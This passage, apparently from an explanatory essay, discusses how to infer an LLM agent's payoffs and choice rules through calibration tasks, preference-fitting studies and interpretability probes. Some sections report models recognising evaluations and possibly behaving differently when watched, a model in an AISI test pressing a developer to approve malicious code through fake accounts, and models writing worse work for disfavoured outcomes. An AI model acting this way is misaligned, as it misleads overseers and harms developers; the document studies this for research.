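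*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether language models submit true lists. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played five agents on each side of a market. The prompt told each agent its preferences and how the mechanism worked, so the researchers could compare every submitted list with the true one. In two markets that earlier researchers had used with people, the models submitted true lists in 95 per cent of cases under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 per cent for people. If mistakes are independent, all five lists are true in about 77 per cent of markets at this rate.

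Strategy-proofness did not fully predict which mechanisms produced true lists:

- *Random serial dictatorship*, in which agents choose one after another in a random order, is strategy-proof. The models told the truth 99 to 100 per cent of the time.
- *Top trading cycles*, in which agents in effect trade their priority with different partners, is also strategy-proof. Gemini told the truth only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.
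- *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, which changes the original mechanism to give hosts better matches, is not strategy-proof. The models still told the truth in 87 per cent of cases in the same two markets, compared with about 70 per cent for people.

The models were also less truthful when the researchers described the market as one for jobs than when they described it as one for high schools or nurseries, although the preferences and mechanisms were the same. A reader of the lists could mistake this effect of wording for a difference in preferences.

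A perfectly rational agent might submit a false list to a strategy-proof mechanism, because the mechanism guarantees only that a true list is never worse than a false one, and sometimes the two are equally good. If a host ranks X above Y but knows that X will certainly refuse, it gets the same partner whether it puts X first or last. Hoshino and colleagues told every agent everyone else's preferences, so some false lists in their experiment may have been harmless in this way. An observer can read lists as preferences with more confidence when the hosts are unsure who will accept them and are allowed to rank every partner.

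A true list ranks partners by what the host expects to gain, so a low rank may reflect a belief that the partner will do the job badly. The guarantee also assumes that the host wants a partner with a high payoff. Under deferred acceptance, a host that sought the lowest payoff would do best to submit its list in reverse.

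## Learning the rule where payoffs are known, and looking inside the agent

Hoshino and colleagues could tell true lists from false ones because they had given each agent its preferences in the prompt. An observer can likewise use a task with known payoffs to learn a selection rule instead of assuming one. The rule is then the only unknown in the equation p(R) = π, so the observer can solve for it and use it in tasks with unknown payoffs.

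### Calibrating the rule

The method has four steps:

1. Give the agent tasks with stated payoffs. A developer might say that the only aim is to earn points, and that tool A earns one point and tool B none.
2. Vary the points, the order of the list and the wording of the descriptions over many runs, and fit a rule to the picks.
3. Watch the agent choose between T1, T2 and T3 in a task where nobody has told it what to value.
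4. Hold the fitted rule fixed and find the payoffs that reproduce those picks.

Suppose the agent picks the option worth one point more in 88 per cent of the calibration runs. Under the softmax rule, β is then ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Choice rates of 60, 30 and 10 per cent for T1, T2 and T3 then imply payoff gaps of 0.35 between T1 and T2 and 0.55 between T2 and T3, half as large as with β = 1. If the agent had picked the option worth one point less in 88 per cent of runs, β would be about −2 and T3 would have the highest payoff. Calibration can therefore rule out the negated pair, which varying the menu cannot do.

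It can also distinguish between the two explanations of the position habit in the earlier example. Either the agent took the top entry without weighing anything in 40 per cent of runs, or the top position added a fixed amount to a tool's logit. To find out which, a developer can list a worthless tool above a very valuable one. In the first case the agent will still pick the worthless tool about 40 per cent of the time, but in the second it will almost never do so if the payoff gap is large enough.

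The method rests on two assumptions:

- *Adopted payoffs.* In the calibration tasks, the agent's payoffs are the ones the developer stated.
- *Same rule.* The agent turns payoffs into picks in the same way in the calibration tasks and in the tasks of interest.

Both are normative assumptions. An agent could follow the points during calibration and pick from habit everywhere else, and its habitual picks would fit any payoffs for T1, T2 and T3. The observer also has to assume that the rule is fairly simple, because calibration covers only some of the possible payoffs.

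If the agent only partly adopts the payoffs it is given, the results can be misleading. Suppose β is 2, but the agent also has a preference for B worth half a point. When A earns the point, A leads by only half a point and the agent picks it in 73 per cent of runs. A developer who believes the lead is a full point will estimate β at 1 and later infer payoff gaps twice their true size. Swapping the points between the tools fixes this. When B earns the point, the agent picks B in 95 per cent of runs, and the average of the two log ratios (1 and 3) gives the correct β. But swapping doesn't help if a point is worth half as much to the agent as the developer thinks, because here too the choices can't separate precision from the scale of the payoffs.

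### Learning human biases from known rewards

The method comes from research on people. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, wanted machines to correct for human biases without anyone listing them first. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later.

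The experiment placed simulated agents on a 14-by-14 grid where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would lead. Each had a version with softmax noise and one without. A neural network learned an agent's way of planning from 7,000 examples with known rewards. The researchers then froze the network and adjusted their guesses about the rewards in 1,000 other examples until its output matched the agent's behaviour.

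The table shows how much reward someone would collect by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The figures are averages of the results that Shah and colleagues give for each agent.

| Where the rule comes from | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
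| Network that assumes optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Exact planner that assumes roughly optimal choice | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the rule did better than both fixed assumptions when the same kind of network did the planning, but such networks plan only approximately. For the optimal agent, exact planning recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the learned rule. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning far exceeds the benefit of learning the biases. The full results seem more favourable to learning, since the exact planner lost about half the reward when the agents were noisy. But an observer who knew about the noise could have built it into the exact planner. The problem should be smaller for an agent that makes one pick from a short menu, because the observer can fit a few parameters and doesn't need a network that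 plans.

Shah and colleagues also tried to learn the rule and the rewards together, with no known rewards. The average score was 86.4 per cent when the network started out as an optimal planner, and 2.6 per cent when it did not. The behaviour did not show whether the agents were seeking the rewards or avoiding them, so that information had to come from the starting point.

A known bias can even make an agent's payoffs easier to infer from its choices. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so its path reveals nothing about them. An optimistic agent accepts the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, an agent known to overrate unreliable tools might try one that a more careful agent would avoid, revealing which result it wants.

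All of these agents were simulated, and each followed one rule. Shah and colleagues call the same-rule assumption very strong for real people, who probably have different habits for different kinds of task.

### Three language models in three dilemmas

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested how well language models adopt the preferences that a prompt gives them. The paper, from October 2026, covers Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games against a scripted partner, for one to five rounds, with ten tokens to allocate in each round:

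- In the *public goods game*, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together.
- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
- In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, both players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

Every game also had an environmental outcome, which the prompt reported separately from the tokens. The researchers assumed that a model's payoff from a game is

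$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\Big\{w_m\big[(1-a)X + aY\big] - w_q\,|X-Y| + w_e E\Big\},$$

where X and Y are the model's and the partner's earnings and E is the environmental outcome. The weights $w_m$, $w_q$ and $w_e$ measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The number a is the partner's share of the concern for money.

The selection rule has five parameters. Besides precision, they are a discount factor, a tendency to repeat the last action (b), the share of decisions in which the model looks only one round ahead (ω) and the rate of random lapses (ε). With eleven possible actions, from 0 to 10 tokens, the probability of action x is

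$$P(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{far}}(x) + \omega\,p_{\text{near}}(x)\big] + \frac{\varepsilon}{11}.$$

Here $p_{\text{far}}$ and $p_{\text{near}}$ are the softmax probabilities for a model that plans to the end of the game and for one that looks one round ahead. Both depend on precision and $b$.

The researchers wrote 24 persona profiles, which told the model in ordinary language what to care about, such as only its own earnings, or the environment and equality in equal measure. One profile gave no weight to anything, so only the other 23 had a target for comparison. Each combination of model, profile and game had 500 scenarios, and the model played 100 of them ten times each. The repeats show how noisy the choices are, and the varied scenarios put the motives in conflict. The models also answered 15 sets of one-off questions of the kind economists use to elicit preferences,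 such as how to split a sum of money.

Abels and colleagues then inferred the weights from the choices, without using the instructions, and compared the two.

| Setting | Correlation between intended and inferred weights | Environmental weight inferred when the instruction was to value only the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.88 |
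| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| One-off questions | 0.83 | 0.95 |

These correlations are high partly because many of the targets are extreme. Instructions to put a third or a half of the weight on money led to almost the same average estimates in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. So a developer can probably make an agent give most of the weight to speed, but can't rely on it to give speed exactly twice as much weight as price.

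The paper also tests the adopted-payoffs assumption directly. The researchers held the preferences at their instructed values and fitted only the selection rule, as in step 2 of calibration. This version predicted unseen choices less accurately than the version that inferred both the preferences and the rule, in every game and on all six measures. The models seem not to have fully adopted the preferences in their prompts. If so, a rule calibrated on those preferences would absorb some of the difference between the instructed preferences and the models' actual ones.

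The 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma is harder to interpret. The models may have followed the instruction poorly or not at all in that game. The game may also separate the motives poorly. Heavy extraction depletes the stock and lowers both players' returns, so a selfish player and an environmentalist often have reason to show the same restraint. The statistical model's prior mean for the environmental weight is one third, and an uninformative game would leave the estimate close to that.

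The starting assumptions also matter for the selection rule. Abels and colleagues chose priors (probabilities assigned before analysing the data) that favour far-sighted and precise agents. For example, half of the prior probability for precision lies on values at which a purely selfish agent is at least 19 times as likely to choose an action as an alternative worth one token less. The model does not allow negative precision. A low contribution could come from selfishness or short-sightedness, and the priors favour selfishness until the choices provide evidence of short-sightedness. Abels and colleagues say that estimating preferences and decision-making jointly does not establish a unique way to separate them.

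The same-rule assumption has some support. Payoffs and rules fitted in one game predicted choices in another, usually at least as accurately as the assumption that the model acts optimally on its instructions. But all three games used similar descriptions of their rules, tokens and partner.

The support weakens when the format changes. When the models had no persona, their answers to one-off questions suggested that they cared about a partner's earnings as much as their own, but their play in the games suggested that they hardly cared about the partner at all. The gap remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. An observer who had calibrated on the one-off questions would have predicted more generous play than the games showed.

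### What a version for partner choice would need

In these games the prompt disclosed the partner's strategy, so the model did not have to guess it. Abels and colleagues warn that, with unknown partners, wrong expectations could end up in the inferred preferences. An experiment on partner choice would therefore have to state how often each partner succeeds, or measure the agent's beliefs separately. It would also need

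- a list of everything the agent might gain from a partner, such as a good result, a low price or work for its own vendor;
- scenarios that set these against each other, for instance a cheap partner that often fails against an expensive one that rarely does;
- terms in the selection rule for list position, for wording and for partners that the agent overlooks (the term for repeating the last action would carry over unchanged);
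- partners that accept every request, or a log that includes the refusals.

In the delegation experiment, GPT-5.5 appeared to prefer GPT-5.4. A developer could calibrate GPT-5.5's selection rule using anonymous partners with stated success rates, and then reveal the names. If GPT-5.5 then picks GPT-5.4 and a rival equally often only when the rival's stated success rate is 10 percentage points higher, the name "GPT-5.4" affects its choices as much as 10 extra points of stated success. That effect might come from loyalty or habit, or from a belief that GPT-5.4's success rate is 10 points higher than stated.

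Raising the stakes would help separate these explanations. If success becomes ten times as valuable, a loyalty with a fixed value should be worth 1 point of success instead of 10, while a belief about success rates should still be worth 10. A habit that adds a fixed amount to the logit would also shrink to 1 point, so the test can identify belief but cannot distinguish loyalty from habit.

### Preferences that do not work as incentives

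Payoffs inferred from one kind of decision may have no influence on another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and on average the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fit. The models have consistent preferences by the usual tests of revealed preference.

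The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcome. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6.

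Urging the models to try hard improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they were able to write better. The promised outcome also affected their writing. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the entries got worse and won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries whose prompt included no promise.

The models wrote no better essays for a preferred outcome than for no outcome at all. So although the low-ranked outcomes were often good too, since most of them also involved saving lives, that does not explain the result. The models may have doubted that a better essay would release the money, in which case their beliefs would explain it. If they did not doubt this, the rankings describe how the models answer questions about outcomes, not what they work for.

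Either way, a developer who wants to set an agent's payoffs for calibration shouldn't rely on promising it outcomes it ranks highly. Similarly, payoffs inferred from an agent's tool choices may predict its later tool choices but not how hard it will work with the tool it picks.

### Calibration tasks look like tests

Ordinary work rarely comes with points and stated success rates, so an agent may well suspect that a calibration task is a test. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures on this from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. Readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about how far this awareness changes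 what the model does, or in which direction. The true rates could also be higher. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Suppose an agent follows its payoffs with a precision of 2 when it suspects a test and a precision of 1 at work. An observer who measures the precision in a test and applies it to the agent's choices at work will infer payoff gaps that are half their true size, though in the right order. The error is worse if the agent treats all vendors fairly only when it suspects an audit, because the observer would then miss its bias at work.

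A dispute of this kind has already arisen over safety tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which the model pressed a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if training caused it, but may not if awareness did.

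A developer can make calibration less conspicuous by building it into ordinary work. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest translation and say that nothing else matters, which sets the payoffs without mentioning points. The developer could also fit the rule separately to runs with and without signs of suspicion, but those signs may be getting harder to find in what a model writes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening.

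### What weights and activations add

A developer can also look inside the model, at its *weights* (the numbers learned in training) and its *activations* (the numbers it computes from the weights and the prompt while producing an answer). The observer in the 2018 theorem sees neither. Two agents that make the same picks can work very differently inside. An agent that weighs the tools against each other has to compute how good they are, but one that always takes the top entry in the list doesn't. Internal evidence can therefore rule out pairings of selection rule and payoffs that fit every pick.

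The simplest instrument is a *linear probe*. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it using the example of cats. Researchers run a model on many texts about cats and average its activations, which gives a direction in the space of possible activations. When later activations point in that direction, the model is probably processing something about cats.

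For partner choice, a developer could train a probe on prompts that state how reliable each partner is, then use it to read how reliable the agent considers partners it has been told nothing about. The developer could also artificially hold that reading constant while changing the partner's name. If the agent's picks stop following the name, its preference probably came from confidence in the partner. If they still follow the name, the preference has another source, possibly loyalty or habit.

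*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes to study GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move through grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance, but useless objects affected it. In mazes with a key but no door to open, the agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

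These moves alone do not show whether the agent values keys, has a habit of collecting them or thinks there is a door. The probes help somewhat with the last possibility, because they recovered a rough internal map showing the agent's position and the goal, and the agent's actions broadly fitted that map. When an agent makes a wrong move, researchers can check whether the move would have been right on its internal map. If so, the error lies in the agent's beliefs. However, the map does not show how much the agent values keys.

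Arghal and colleagues examined the agent's internals because judging goals by behaviour has known weaknesses. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the skill rather than the goal, and an agent with bad goals may behave well when that is useful to it. They also cite Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who argue that behavioural measures of goals work poorly when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact. Partner choice often has all of these features. For example, an agent that has to deliver a report by Friday has a coarse goal that many partners could serve, is unsure how good each partner is, and deals with agents that make their own choices.

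Nobody can yet read a complete selection rule out of a large language model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which also makes its stated reasons a less reliable guide to its choices. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

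The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, discusses an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that roughly 90 per cent of the units in a preliminary audit of one model have one main job. thezvi considers this important but does not think it means that researchers will soon understand these models completely.

### Why the labels still need an assumption

Even when a unit has one clear job, researchers have to label it "payoff" or "rule" themselves, and they can get the label wrong. Astral Codex Ten mentions a pattern of activity that researchers took to mean "God", though patterns of that kind might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. A direction labelled "payoff" might similarly respond to any praise in a tool's description.

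Suppose one part of a network computes a score for each tool, and a later part picks the tool with the highest score. If we reverse the sign of every score and of the weights applied to the scores, the network makes the same picks. So even perfect readings of the activations would show the scores but not whether a high score means that the agent gains a lot or loses a lot.

A probe gets its sign from its training examples, so a probe for payoffs needs examples with known payoffs. Researchers must assume that the agent adopted the payoffs they stated, and that the probe's direction means the same thing in ordinary work. These assumptions are similar to the two behind calibration.

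A component's effects elsewhere in the agent's work can make it more reasonable to call it a "payoff" or a "habit". Suppose a component raises the score of one vendor's tools. "Payoff" is a natural name if the component also makes the agent search for that vendor, wait when its service is busy and accept higher prices, but "habit" seems better if it affects only the final choice between two listed tools. This test assumes that payoffs guide many kinds of decision at once. The rankings that Zhou and Ackerman fitted would fail it, because they predicted choices between outcomes very well but had no detectable effect on the writing.
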